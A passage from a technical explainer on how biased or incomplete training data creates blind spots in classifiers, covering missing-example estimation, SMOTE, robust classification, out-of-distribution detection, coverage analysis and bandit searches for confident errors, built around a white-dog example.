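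The 2018 version also used the Adult dataset, as Zadrozny had. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the biased sampling slightly favoured people with more education. SMOTE clearly improved logistic regression, and it did at least as well as no correction with a random forest and a neural network.

This improvement is hard to attribute to the recovery of missing examples. Chung and colleagues also tried two established weighting methods, which had access to the test inputs, and neither improved on the original training data. They suspected that the training and test data were similarly distributed, which would have left little bias for SMOTE to correct. The improvement may instead have come from a change in the balance between high and low earners, since the F1 score they used is sensitive to how many high earners a model finds.

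In both experiments, the researchers created the duplicates themselves by drawing repeatedly from an existing dataset, which is close to the sampling process that Chao92 assumes. To test the method on real overlapping sources, they paid crowdworkers three cents per record for four collections.

| Task | Records collected | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Relate tech companies' revenue to their number of employees | 2,722 | The whole crowdsourced collection |
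| Relate basketball players' height and weight | 471 | All 439 active NBA players |
| Predict films' revenue from their budgets | 300 | Films released from 1995 to 2015 |
| Relate colleges' tuition fees to their ranking | 300 | A separate list of 220 colleges |

In the 2018 version, weighting had the lowest error on the basketball data and the highest on the other three datasets. The synthetic methods were more consistent. According to the text, they at least roughly matched the uncorrected model on all four tasks, but according to a caption in the same paper, they did worse than it on college fees. In the revised version, which fitted curves instead of straight lines, both synthetic methods improved predictions for films. On the basketball data, they matched the uncorrected model's test error, and kernel density sampling had the smallest generalisation error.

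The crowdsourced tests contain realistic bias, since workers are more likely to name famous players and popular films, but none of them removes a whole subgroup. The technology test is the least informative about missing examples because its test data come from the same workers. If every worker overlooked small start-ups, they would be missing from the test data too. In the film experiment, workers collected films released between 1995 and 2018, so the test years fall within the range of the training data.

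The revised version also includes photographs of cats and dogs, with almost no black cats in the training data. Weighting helped little, possibly because weights lose influence as neural networks train, as Byrd and Lipton had found.

Chung and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no method always beat the original data and that all of them sometimes failed. They were more optimistic in the revised version, concluding that synthetic examples usually do little harm at worst and often help considerably when the training data are biased. The evidence for little harm is stronger than the evidence for considerable help, because several of the gains were in generalisation error alone.

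A larger comparison by Sakho and colleagues also gives reason for caution about SMOTE. They tested it and other ways of rebalancing rare classes on 13 tabular datasets, using logistic regression and two tree-based methods. On most datasets, training without rebalancing was competitive. When they made the rare class much rarer, one of their own modifications of SMOTE did well. They were correcting for rare labels rather than biased sampling, but they generated examples in the same way.

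### When every source leaves out the same subgroup

Suppose five sources each list the same 20 black dogs, and none of them lists white dogs. The combined collection has 100 records of 20 distinct examples, each appearing five times. No example appears only once, so the estimated coverage is 1. The estimate of γ² is negative and is set to zero, which gives an estimate of N = 20. The estimated number of missing examples is therefore zero, and it would be zero however many white dogs the population contained.

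Good-Turing correctly estimates how likely the sources are to supply something new, but these sources never supply a white dog. Adding more sources that follow the same rule would only make the estimate look more certain.

A single source without that rule would raise the estimate of missing animals above zero. If a sixth source added ten white dogs, each appearing once, coverage would fall to 0.91 and the estimated total would rise to 34, which suggests four missing animals. If the population really contained 20 white dogs, ten would be missing, so the estimate would still be too low. The developer would also have ten photographs of white dogs, which are more useful than the estimate.

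Statisticians can estimate the size of a hidden population, such as the people killed in a war, by comparing overlapping lists of its members and inferring from the overlap how many people no list contains. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that every such estimate needs an assumption about how the recorded people relate to the unrecorded ones, and that this assumption can't be tested with the lists.

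Suppose 60 people appear on both of two lists, 30 on the first only and 20 on the second only. If being on one list is unrelated to being on the other, the number on neither is 30 × 20/60 = 10. But people on one list may be more likely to be on the other, because both depend on contact with officials. If the odds of being on the second list are five times as high for people on the first as for people not on it, the number on neither is 50. Both assumptions fit the three observed numbers perfectly, and assuming a still stronger link can give any larger number.

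Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that researchers should not produce an estimate if they can't justify the assumption behind it from what they know about the lists. The same standard would rule out many uses of Chao92 on training data, because a developer who doesn't know how the examples in each source were chosen can't justify assuming that the missing ones had a fair chance of inclusion.

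Near-zero chances cause trouble as well as zero ones. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, consider people with different probabilities p of appearing on at least one list. Even if researchers somehow knew p for everyone they recorded, they would have to count each recorded person as 1/p people. The mean squared error of this estimate is

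N × (average of 1/p − 1)

where N is the true population size and the average covers the whole population. If p is spread evenly between zero and one, the average of 1/p is infinite, because of the few people with probabilities very close to zero.

Johndrow and colleagues propose estimating only the *observable* population, meaning the people whose probability of being recorded exceeds some threshold. With 1,000 such people and a threshold of 0.1, the estimate's typical error (root mean squared error) is at most about 95. With a threshold of 0.001, that upper bound rises to about 1,000, as large as the population itself. People with no chance of being recorded fall outside the observable population at any threshold. An honest description of a training set would therefore state which cases its sources could have supplied, as well as how many they probably missed.

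Recent work applies the same statistics to AI systems before deployment. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, define a measure of how much of a system's use will fall in situations with too little data:

B(τ) = the total probability of situations with fewer than τ examples

They applied it to wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking, and to 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis. In both cases, about 95% of the probability lay in situations with fewer than five examples. The sensor figure comes from dividing situations very finely by orientation and intensity of movement, and a coarser division gives a lower figure.

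This measure assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as deployment, so a biased source makes it unreliable too. Pal and colleagues made it even less sensitive by using each situation's share of the sample as its probability, so a situation that never appeared gets a probability of zero. For the 100 company records, this calculation with τ = 1 gives a blind spot of zero, while Good-Turing gives 40%.

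A more direct check is to list every combination of recorded properties and see which are missing from the data. Pal and colleagues described each moment of sensor data by one of 14 activities, one of six ranges of tilt and one of three levels of intensity. Of the 252 combinations, 78 appeared in their data. Some of the others may be physically impossible, but a developer can go through the list and consider which could occur. In the same way, a table of species against colour would have an empty cell for white dogs. The check needs no duplicates or assumptions about the sources, but somebody must have recognised colour as relevant and recorded it, and subgroup audits often fail at this step.

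### Why synthetic examples do not include a white dog

Suppose a developer knows that dogs are missing from the collection and uses SMOTE to generate 100 more. In the worked example, every training dog has the same colour and shape features, (−2, −1). SMOTE interpolates between existing points, and because these are identical, it produces 100 more black dogs.

Some variation in the dogs' colour would make little difference. If their colour readings ranged from −2.5 to −1.5, every interpolated dog would fall in that range, far from the white dog's +2. Sakho and colleagues prove that SMOTE can't produce a point outside the *convex hull* of the class's support, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every example the class can produce. The training support for dogs contains only black ones, so its convex hull does too.

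They also prove that SMOTE becomes more repetitive as the data grow. With the standard setting of five neighbours, the typical distance between a new example and its starting point is proportional to (5/n)^(1/d), where n is the number of examples in the class and d is the number of features. With two features, going from 100 to 10,000 examples reduces this distance tenfold. SMOTE also produces too few examples near the edge of the class's support, where its unusual members are.

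Kernel density sampling has no such strict limit, because random noise can in principle move an example anywhere. But a black dog would need a shift of 4 units in colour to become white. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, that is a shift of eight standard deviations, which has a probability below one in a quadrillion.

More noise would make white dogs less rare, but it would also corrupt the labels. A dog's shape is only 2 units away from a cat's, so if the developer adds the same amount of noise to both features, the sampler will produce dogs with a cat's shape much more often than dogs with white fur. Those cat-shaped examples would be labelled "dog" and would teach the model to ignore shape. The developer could add noise to colour alone only if they already knew that colour was the shortcut.

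Interpolating between the classes doesn't help either. Any point between a black dog at (−2, −1) and a white cat at (2, 1) has a colour reading twice its shape reading, so interpolation can't produce the white dog at (2, −1). SMOTE's synthetic dogs push the model's weights in the same direction as the original dogs, (2, 1), so the trained model still classifies the white dog as a cat.

The image experiment of Chung and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because its training data contained a very small number of black cats. In the worked example, even a few black cats rule out the colour rule, including for white dogs. Synthetic copies of those cats can speed up the training, but they can't be made if the data contains no black cats.

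Chung and colleagues expect the method to work under two conditions. The missing examples must result from a systematic bias, and their features must be similar to those of examples that the sources rarely recorded. If the gaps are random, they expect the method to do little more than cautious oversampling. They also doubt that it would help when a model needs extreme cases to learn properly. The original white dog example meets the first condition but not the second, because the sources recorded only black dogs.

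## Flagging inputs that the training data did not cover

Interpolating between examples of black dogs doesn't produce a white one. Instead of filling this gap in the training data, a developer can try to make the system flag inputs that fall within it, so that it gives an uncertain answer for a white dog or refers the case to a person. This doesn't teach the model to recognise white dogs, but it may keep a confident error from going unnoticed.

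### A classifier that assumes the worst

*Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) treats training as a game between two players. The first chooses the probability that the model gives each label, aiming for a low loss on deployment inputs. The second chooses the true label probabilities, aiming for a high loss. These true probabilities must match certain averages measured on the training data, such as the average colour and shape of the cats.

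These averages don't restrict the labels of white dogs, because the collection has none. If the first player predicts "cat" for white dogs with 94% confidence, as the ordinarily trained model does in the worked example, the second player can label them all dogs. The loss, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true label, is then 4.1 bits per animal. A prediction of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit whichever label the second player chooses, so it is the safest answer.

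Solving the game gives a classifier of the form

P(y | x) ∝ exp(r(x) × θ·f(x, y)), where r(x) = p_train(x) / p_deploy(x)

Here f(x, y) is the list of features being averaged and θ holds the learned weights. With two labels and the features of the worked example, this becomes

score = r(x) × (a × colour + b × shape)

Suppose the four kinds of animal are equally common at deployment, and the weights are k(2, 1), as before.

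| Animal | Share of training data | Share at deployment | r | Ordinary score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cat | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 5k | 10k |
| Black dog | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | −5k | −10k |
| White dog | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3k | 0 |
| Black cat | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | −3k | 0 |

A score of zero means a probability of 50%, and the white dog's score stays at zero however large k becomes.

The ratio r is the inverse of the importance weight. For a white dog the importance weight is undefined, but r is simply zero.

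The method also predicts 50% for unseen animals that the ordinary model classifies correctly. If the colour feature distinguished ginger from white, a ginger cat would also have a training density of zero and a prediction of 50%. Whether the 50% prediction is better on average depends on how often the ordinary model extrapolates correctly. If that model has 94% confidence in every extrapolated label, its average loss is lower than that of the 50% prediction only if more than about 77% of those labels are correct.

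Liu and Ziebart compared their robust classifier with ordinary and importance-weighted logistic regression on four public datasets, drawing 50 biased training samples from each. The robust classifier's average loss was significantly below 1 bit, the loss from always answering 50%, on all four. On three of them, the other two methods had average losses significantly above 1 bit, even with heavy regularisation. On the fourth, which concerns nursery school applications, the other two methods beat the robust classifier because their extrapolations tended to be right. The comparison used log loss, which penalises confident errors severely, so it does not show that the robust classifier labelled more cases correctly.

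Like temperature scaling, a positive r changes the model's confidence but not its label, as *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) points out. If the collection had a few white dogs and the model still scored them as cats, a small r would lower its confidence to just above 50%, but the answer would still be "cat", so the change would help only if someone acted on the low confidence.

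### Estimating and relaxing the density ratio

The robust method needs r(x) for every input it classifies. As in importance weighting, developers can estimate r(x) by training a second classifier with unlabelled deployment inputs, but this classifier can also miss the gap in the training data.

In *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, Liu and Ziebart (2017) estimated the ratio with logistic regression on the plain features, which they considered enough in most cases. It isn't enough for cats and dogs, because average colour and average shape are both zero in the training data and at deployment. Logistic regression therefore finds no difference between the two sets and estimates a ratio of 1 for every animal, which leaves the white dog's score of 3k unreduced. Adding the product of colour and shape as a feature would fix this, since the product is +2 for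 every training animal and −2 for white dogs and black cats.

With many features, most deployment inputs look unlike the training data, and the original method's classifier predicts probabilities close to 50% for much of the input space. Liu and Ziebart's 2017 paper addresses this by letting the developer declare that some features, called *views*, carry over to deployment. Each view gets its own density ratio, and the remaining features keep the joint one.

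If the developer declares that shape carries over, its ratio is 1, because half the animals have a dog's shape in both training and deployment. Colour keeps the joint ratio of zero. The white dog's score is then 1 × b × (−1) + 0 × a × 2 = −b, and the model correctly classifies it as a dog. If the developer declares colour instead, the score is 2a and the model misclassifies it as a cat. Liu and Ziebart chose the views in their experiments by measuring how much two distributions differ. Measuring one feature at a time wouldn't help the developer choose between colour and shape here, because each has the same distribution in training as at deployment.

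Where the chosen views carried over, the gains were large. One test sorted documents into six categories, training on English and French versions and testing on German and French ones. Ordinary logistic regression had a loss of 11.04, the original robust method 2.44 and the version with views 1.88. Guessing evenly among six categories gives a loss of about 2.58 bits, so the original method's predictions were barely more informative than an even guess.

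Segovia-Martín and colleagues weight both the training examples and the predictions. Suppose white dogs make up 0.1% of the training data and 25% of deployment. Full importance weighting would count each white dog in the training data 250 times. With a cap of 10, their method counts each one 10 times and applies the rest of the correction to the prediction, multiplying the model's score on white dogs by 0.04 (10/250). If the training data contains no white dogs, this multiplier is zero and the prediction is again 50%.

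In *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) train the ratio estimator together with a deep classifier. On three image benchmarks, the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy better than with ordinary training or temperature scaling. However, they warn that the learned weights are no longer true density ratios, so the guarantee of 50% confidence where the training density is zero no longer strictly applies.

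### Measuring distance from the training data

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* scores how unfamiliar each input is. The system can then *abstain* on inputs that score above a threshold, usually by referring them to a person. Unlike the robust classifier, most detectors don't need a sample of deployment inputs.

The simplest detectors use the model's own confidence, which stays high on a white dog because the shortcut still appears to fit. Others measure distance, commonly the Mahalanobis distance, in the model's *features*. Features here are the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, which the last layer uses to compute the label scores.

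1. Pass every training example through the network and record its features, φ(x).
2. Compute the average features of each class, μ_c, and a single covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how features vary within classes.
3. For a new input, compute its squared distance to each class, d_c = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c). Dividing by the covariance makes a difference count for less in directions where the training data vary a lot.
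4. Take the smallest of these distances as the score.
5. Choose a threshold that accepts, say, 95% of familiar inputs, and refer anything above it.

In the worked example, suppose the animals vary around their class averages with a standard deviation of 1 in colour and 0.5 in shape. The white dog is then 4 standard deviations from the average cat in shape and 4 from the average dog in colour. If the detector uses both features, the dog's squared distance to either class is 16. With normally distributed features, the 95% threshold is about 6, so the detector flags the dog.

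But a trained network may not keep both numbers. Suppose its last layer of features has only 2 × colour + shape, which is all it needs to classify the training animals. The average cat is at 5, the average dog at −5 and the white dog at 3. The standard deviation within each class is about 2.06, so the white dog's squared distance from the average cat is 0.94. This is below the threshold for one feature, about 3.84, so the detector accepts the white dog as an ordinary cat.

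*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when familiar and novel inputs overlap, and gives algorithms for some cases in which they don't. Photographs of white dogs never overlap with those of the training animals, but the two groups overlap in the network's internal representation when the network discards the difference between them.

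### New combinations of familiar features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced the same failure in a real network. They trained it on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could flag dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one, was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

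The problem persists with many more classes. In tests of 14 models trained on ImageNet, an image collection covering 1,000 kinds of object, detectors based on the models' output scores accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples to estimate the best result any detector could get from a model's features. By this estimate, even a detector using the features of a very large model pretrained on internet images would have more than 5% error on a difficult set of new object classes.

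Detectors tend to accept unfamiliar inputs that share a conspicuous attribute with a known class. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) found that a model with zebras as a known class accepted striped textures as familiar. In an almond-sorting task, blanched almonds were the only mostly white class, and other pale objects were harder to separate from the known classes. The white dog poses the same problem because its colour matches that of the cats in the training data.

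Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, study objects built from familiar parts in unfamiliar arrangements. A detector that summarises the whole image can overlook one odd part, and one that checks small patches separately misses an odd arrangement of normal parts. Their method divides an object into named parts and checks both how each part looks and how the parts fit together. On a benchmark of bird species, it cut the rate of wrongly accepted images by about 55%. It may help less with white dogs, whose parts are arranged normally, because the detector would have to flag them by the colour of their coats.

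Another approach is to combine distance measures. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) found the distance to the nearest training example unsatisfactory on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. They added the Mahalanobis distance and reported better accuracy than earlier methods on standard benchmarks, both for these inputs and for inputs unlike the training data.

Some developers fit the detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show that the usual test overstates how well this works, because it uses further images from the same outlier dataset used for fitting. They also tested detectors on outliers from a dataset left out of the fitting.

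| Detector | Familiar data | AUROC, same outlier source | AUROC, new outlier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting on outliers | ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Linear, fitted on features | ImageNet | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| No fitting on outliers | CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Linear, fitted on features | CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting the detector on some outliers made it worse at recognising outliers from a new source. The results are averages that include outliers very unlike the training data, so they don't measure performance only on outliers that resemble it. But they suggest that a developer who doesn't know which subgroup is missing shouldn't rely on a detector fitted on other outliers.

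Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also tested *outlier exposure*, which trains the classifier to give uncertain predictions on a set of outliers. This improved detection on most benchmarks but reduced accuracy on familiar classes in altered images by over 10%. In the running example, a developer who used it to flag white dogs might get more wrong answers on ginger cats.

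### Who gets referred

Detection research usually distinguishes new classes from *covariate-shifted* inputs, which belong to known classes but look different from the training examples. A white dog is covariate-shifted because the model already has the label "dog". *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark that counts such inputs as familiar. A detector would score lower on that benchmark for flagging a white dog, even if the classifier mistook the dog for a cat.

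Gutbrod and colleagues argue that in medicine, detecting shifted inputs can matter more than trying to generalise to them, so detection should be tested separately. They evaluated 24 detectors on 14 medical image datasets, with shifts such as a different scanner, surgical smoke or an unseen disease. The detectors that do best on everyday photographs were often not the best for medical images, so a hospital can't pick one from a general ranking and assume it will work.

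Their main measures, AUROC and the error rate at 95% acceptance, describe whole datasets and don't show which patients a system would refer. A threshold that accepts 95% of 1,000 familiar patients refers the other 50. If 50 of the 1,000 are over 85, the referrals could be spread across all ages or consist entirely of this group, with the same acceptance rate.

Li and colleagues give some evidence that models abstain more often on some kinds of familiar input than on others. ImageNet photographs that showed objects from several classes had much higher uncertainty than other familiar images, and detectors had trouble distinguishing them from images of new classes (AUROC about 0.6). A confidence threshold would therefore refer these photographs more often than other familiar images. The finding concerns types of image, and doesn't establish how often the same thing happens to groups of people.

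In the worked example, when the model is 99% confident about its training animals, it is 94% confident that the white dog is a cat. With a threshold of 90%, it refers no animals and gets every white dog and black cat wrong. With a threshold of 95%, it refers all of the white dogs and black cats and none of the others. The higher threshold is safer, but if the animals were patients, one group would always wait for a human decision while everyone else got an immediate answer. The held-out photographs can't show which threshold is better.

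### Counting combinations before training

Developers can also look for gaps before training by checking which combinations of recorded attributes are missing, as with the sensor data earlier. This is called *coverage analysis*. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) call each combination a *pattern*, which can leave any attribute unspecified. A pattern is *uncovered* if fewer examples match it than a chosen threshold, and they suggest about 30 as a rule of thumb.

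Suppose a dataset has 500 white cats and 500 black dogs, half of each photographed indoors, and records species, colour and place. No animal matches the pattern "dog, not black", so none can match "dog, not black, indoors", and listing the second pattern adds nothing. Asudeh and colleagues therefore report only *maximal uncovered patterns*, which become covered when any one of their specified attributes is dropped. Dropping colour leaves 500 dogs and dropping species leaves 500 animals that aren't black, so "dog, not black" is maximal. The only other maximal uncovered pattern is "cat, black".

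Their definition, however, doesn't include the label among the attributes. Without the species label, the dataset has 250 photographs for each combination of colour and place, so the analysis finds no gap. A developer looking for shortcuts that a model might learn must include the label in the combinations counted.

Asudeh and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 people with criminal records in the United States, using sex, age band, race and marital status. With a threshold of 10, every attribute value was covered on its own, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns. One was widowed Hispanic people. The data included only two, both repeat offenders, so a model trained on it could easily predict that all widowed Hispanic people will reoffend.

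They then removed all 100 Hispanic women from the training data to test how the gap affected predictions. A decision tree's accuracy on 20 of these women was below 50%, compared with 76% on a random test set. The figure for the women is rough, because each of the 20 changes it by 5 percentage points. But accuracy was also low for two other groups left out of training, at 39% for women and 59% for men whose race fell under "other". How much accuracy fell depended on how closely the missing group resembled the people who remained.

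The lists can become very long. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb properties with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns at a threshold of 50. Most specified five or six attributes, and fewer than 40 specified exactly two. Developers can start with the short patterns, which describe larger parts of the population. Someone who knows the subject must also decide which attributes to count and remove impossible combinations, such as pregnant men in medical records.

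### Attributes nobody recorded

Coverage analysis can only find gaps in attributes that the dataset records. If the pet dataset recorded place but not colour, the analysis would find no gaps. It also can't check for missing skin tones in most skin image collections, because they don't record skin tone.

*MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for estimating a model's accuracy at deployment. Users write short rules that sort inputs into groups, such as whether a review contains the word "not", and the method reweights labelled examples to match the mix of groups in unlabelled deployment data. In the paper's theory, "hidden" properties bias the estimate. These properties also change between the two datasets and affect accuracy, but users did not think to write rules for them.

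The method's error was up to three times smaller than that of standard reweighting when the rules captured the whole change, and up to two times smaller when the rules were incomplete. Partial knowledge is therefore useful but, as with other reweighting, only for groups with some labelled examples. For cats and dogs sorted by place, the method would estimate 100% accuracy at deployment.

Recording the right attribute can let a developer do more than flag the gap. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) considers data with two labels and two backgrounds in which one of the four combinations is missing. Suppose a collection has black cats, white cats and black dogs but no white dogs, and the developer also has unlabelled deployment photographs with colour recorded. The white animals in those photographs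 must be a mixture of cats, which the developer has examples of, and dogs, so whatever the known white cats don't account for must be the missing dogs.

Ying and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate each group's share at deployment and correct the model's probabilities, without any labelled examples of the missing group. In their experiments, this gave higher accuracy than methods that ignored the missing group. The method requires each group to look the same in training and at deployment. Otherwise, a change in how people photograph white cats, for example, could be mistaken for the arrival of white dogs.

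## Searching unlabelled data for confident errors

The correction for missing white dogs works only if the developer has recorded colour. A developer who doesn't know which attribute matters can instead ask people to check some of the model's answers on inputs from deployment. Checking every answer would be too expensive, so the developer has to choose which ones to check.

Lakkaraju and colleagues treat this choice as a search problem. The searcher has a pool of unlabelled inputs, a model that returns a label and a confidence for each, and an *oracle*, usually a person, who can provide the true labels for a limited number of inputs. The searcher does not need the training data or access to the inside of the model, so an organisation can run the search on a model it bought from another company.

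The search concerns one *critical class*, for which false positives are costly. It covers only the inputs that the model assigned to this class with confidence above a threshold. If the class is "cat", the searcher looks through the animals that the model confidently labelled as cats, and every dog among them is a confident error. Each query earns

utility = (1 if the model was wrong, 0 if it was right) − γ × cost of the query

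The number γ sets how much the cost matters. For text, the cost rises with the number of words the oracle must read. The goal is to maximize total utility within a fixed budget of queries.

### Why uncertain answers are the wrong place to look

Developers with a labelling budget often use *active learning*, which in its simplest form means labelling the inputs the model is least confident about. Those labels tend to improve the model most, but they don't reveal confident errors, which occur on inputs where the model's confidence is high.

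In the worked example, the model is 94% confident that a white dog is a cat, but only 71% confident that a grey cat with a colour reading of 0 is a cat. A searcher who starts with the least confident answers checks the grey cats first, and the model is right about all of them. If the pool has 300 grey cats and the searcher can make only 100 queries, the search never reaches a white dog.

If the pool contained no grey cats, however, the same searcher would find the white dogs immediately, because the model is slightly less confident about them than about white cats. How well this method works depends on what else is in the pool, and it did surprisingly well in some of the comparisons below.

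### Grouping the pool by features and confidence

The search that Lakkaraju and colleagues propose assumes that errors caused by biased training data cluster together, and that the available features distinguish those clusters from the rest of the pool. If nothing in the data separated white dogs from white cats, finding one error would not help find the next, and no method could do better than random checking.

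Their method begins by dividing the pool into groups with short descriptions.

1. A standard algorithm lists combinations of feature values that occur often, such as "not black and long nose". Each combination is a candidate group.
2. Each candidate gets a penalty. The penalty is low if its members resemble one another in features and confidence, if they differ from the members of other candidates, and if the description is short.
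3. The method repeatedly picks the candidate that covers the most remaining inputs relative to its penalty, until it has covered the whole pool.
4. If an input fits several of the chosen groups, it goes to the one whose average member is closest.

Confidence matters here because two inputs with similar features, the same predicted label and similar confidence have probably triggered the same rule in the model. If the model misclassified one, it may well have misclassified the other.

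The grouping helps only if it concentrates the errors in a few groups. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when the errors are concentrated. Errors spread evenly over eight groups have an entropy of 3 bits, compared with 1 bit for errors split evenly between two. On their four datasets, the entropy was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. It was also lower than for groups made by k-means, a common clustering method, whether k-means used features, confidence or both.

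### Choosing the next query

The searcher must now decide which group to query. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must balance playing the best one so far against trying the others. Here each group is a machine, or *arm*, and each query is a play.

The algorithm first queries one random input from every group. After that, it picks the group with the highest sum of two numbers, its average utility so far and a bonus for being little explored:

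bonus = √(2 × ln(total queries) / queries in this group)

Suppose one group has had 16 queries with an average utility of 0.6, and another has had 4 with an average of 0.1. Adding their bonuses of 0.61 and 1.22 gives 1.21 and 1.32. The next query goes to the second group because four queries are weak evidence, even though that group has produced fewer errors per query.

A slot machine can pay out forever, but a group of photographs runs out. If 8 of the 20 photographs in a group are errors and the first ten queries find six of them, only two are left among the other ten. Early results therefore exaggerate what the group still has to offer. The algorithm gives each past result a weight:

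weight = inputs left in the group now / inputs left when the result came in

If a group has 20 inputs, of which 5 had been queried when a result came in and 10 have been queried now, the weight of that result is (20 − 10)/(20 − 5) = 10/15, or about 0.67. If the searcher has not queried the group since then, the weight is 1, because the group has not changed. The same weights apply to the query counts in the bonus. Other bandit algorithms for changing rewards discount old results at a fixed rate that the user has to choose.

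### What the bandit search found

The experiments used four datasets, each with a different gap between training and deployment.

| Task | Gap in the training data | Critical class |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a film review sentence is positive | Some subgroups of negative sentences removed | Positive |
| Judge whether a sentence about a film is objective | Some subgroups of sentences removed | Objective |
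| Judge whether an Amazon review is positive | Electronics reviews only, tested on book reviews | Positive |
| Tell cats from dogs in photographs | Only black dogs, and only cats that are not black | Cat |

The searcher could query 20% of the inputs above the confidence threshold of 0.65. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured *regret*, which is how far a search falls short of one that always queries the group with the highest expected utility. When all the algorithms were given the same groups, their bandit algorithm had lower regret than the alternatives on three datasets. On the Amazon reviews, an algorithm with a fixed discount rate did slightly better.

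They also compared the complete method with random checking, checking the least confident answers first, and two methods that check the inputs farthest from the training data. The complete method had the lowest regret on every dataset. The distance-based methods did worse even though they used the training data and the bandit search did not. This is consistent with the worked example, where the white dog is close to the training cats. The model may also label inputs far from the training data correctly.

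In the photograph experiment, one group contained mainly white chihuahuas, another mainly white cats and a third mainly brown dogs. The algorithm queried relatively few of the white cats, which the model had trained on. It queried the chihuahuas often until none were left, and it also returned often to the brown dogs.

These conditions were favourable. Errors were plentiful because the pool included all the dogs of other colours from half of a 25,000-image collection. A budget of 20% is also large, since it would mean labelling 1,000 inputs in a pool of 5,000 above the threshold.

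### Paying for different errors

The hundredth white chihuahua found in this search adds as much utility as the first. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, argue that such a search gives an incomplete picture of a model's *blind spots*, the coherent regions of inputs where it makes many confident errors. The search gets no extra utility for finding a new blind spot, showing how far a known one extends, or finding errors among common inputs instead of very rare ones. A bandit algorithm makes the repetition worse because it returns to regions where it has already found errors. On their version of the cat and dog data, the first five errors found by the best bandit policy were mostly similar photographs of tabby cats near a cage.

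Their alternative rewards a set of errors for how well it covers the pool:

utility = Σ over inputs x in the pool: confidence in x × similarity of x to the nearest error found

The similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two inputs grows. Suppose the pool contains 60 white chihuahuas and 40 white poodles, and the model labels them all "cat" with 90% confidence. Dogs of the same breed have a similarity of 0.8 and dogs of different breeds 0.1. (For simplicity, a photograph's similarity to itself is also 0.8.) Finding one chihuahua is worth 60 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 46.8. A second chihuahua adds nothing, but a poodle adds 40 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 25.2. Under the earlier utility, ignoring costs, finding two chihuahuas would be worth 2, the same as finding one dog of each breed.

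The new utility has *diminishing returns*, meaning that an error never adds more to a set of finds than it would have added to a smaller set within it. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, even for someone who knows where all the errors are. But diminishing returns guarantee that if they use a *greedy* search, which always takes the error that adds the most, they will come within a constant factor of the best set's utility.

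A real searcher doesn't know where the errors are and has to estimate the probability that each input is one. Bansal and Weld start with an estimate based on the model's confidence and update it for each cluster of inputs:

estimated probability = (λ × starting estimate + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + queries in the cluster)

With a starting estimate of 0.1 and λ = 5, three errors in five queries raise the estimated probability of error to 0.35. The search then queries the input with the highest expected gain, which is this probability multiplied by the utility the input would add. In the example, once the searcher has found a chihuahua, another chihuahua has an expected gain of zero, however likely it is to be an error, while a poodle with only a 10% chance of being an error has an expected gain of 2.5.

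On the same four tasks, this search achieved between 24% and 46% more utility than the bandit search. On average it reached about 61% of the utility of the all-knowing greedy search, ranging from 48% on the photographs to 74% on the Amazon reviews. Bansal and Weld acknowledge that the bandit algorithm was not designed to maximise the coverage utility used in this comparison. The results show that their method is better at finding varied errors, but not that it finds more errors. A developer trying to understand a model needs examples from each blind spot, while one who has to correct the records of misclassified patients needs to find as many of them as possible.

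### Errors that the confidence already predicts

A searcher who checks 100 answers given with 65% confidence should expect to find about 35 errors. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that both earlier searches count these errors as discoveries. They argue that the useful finds are places where errors are more common than the confidence implies, because users can already plan for the expected errors.

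They measure this with the *standardised discovery ratio*:

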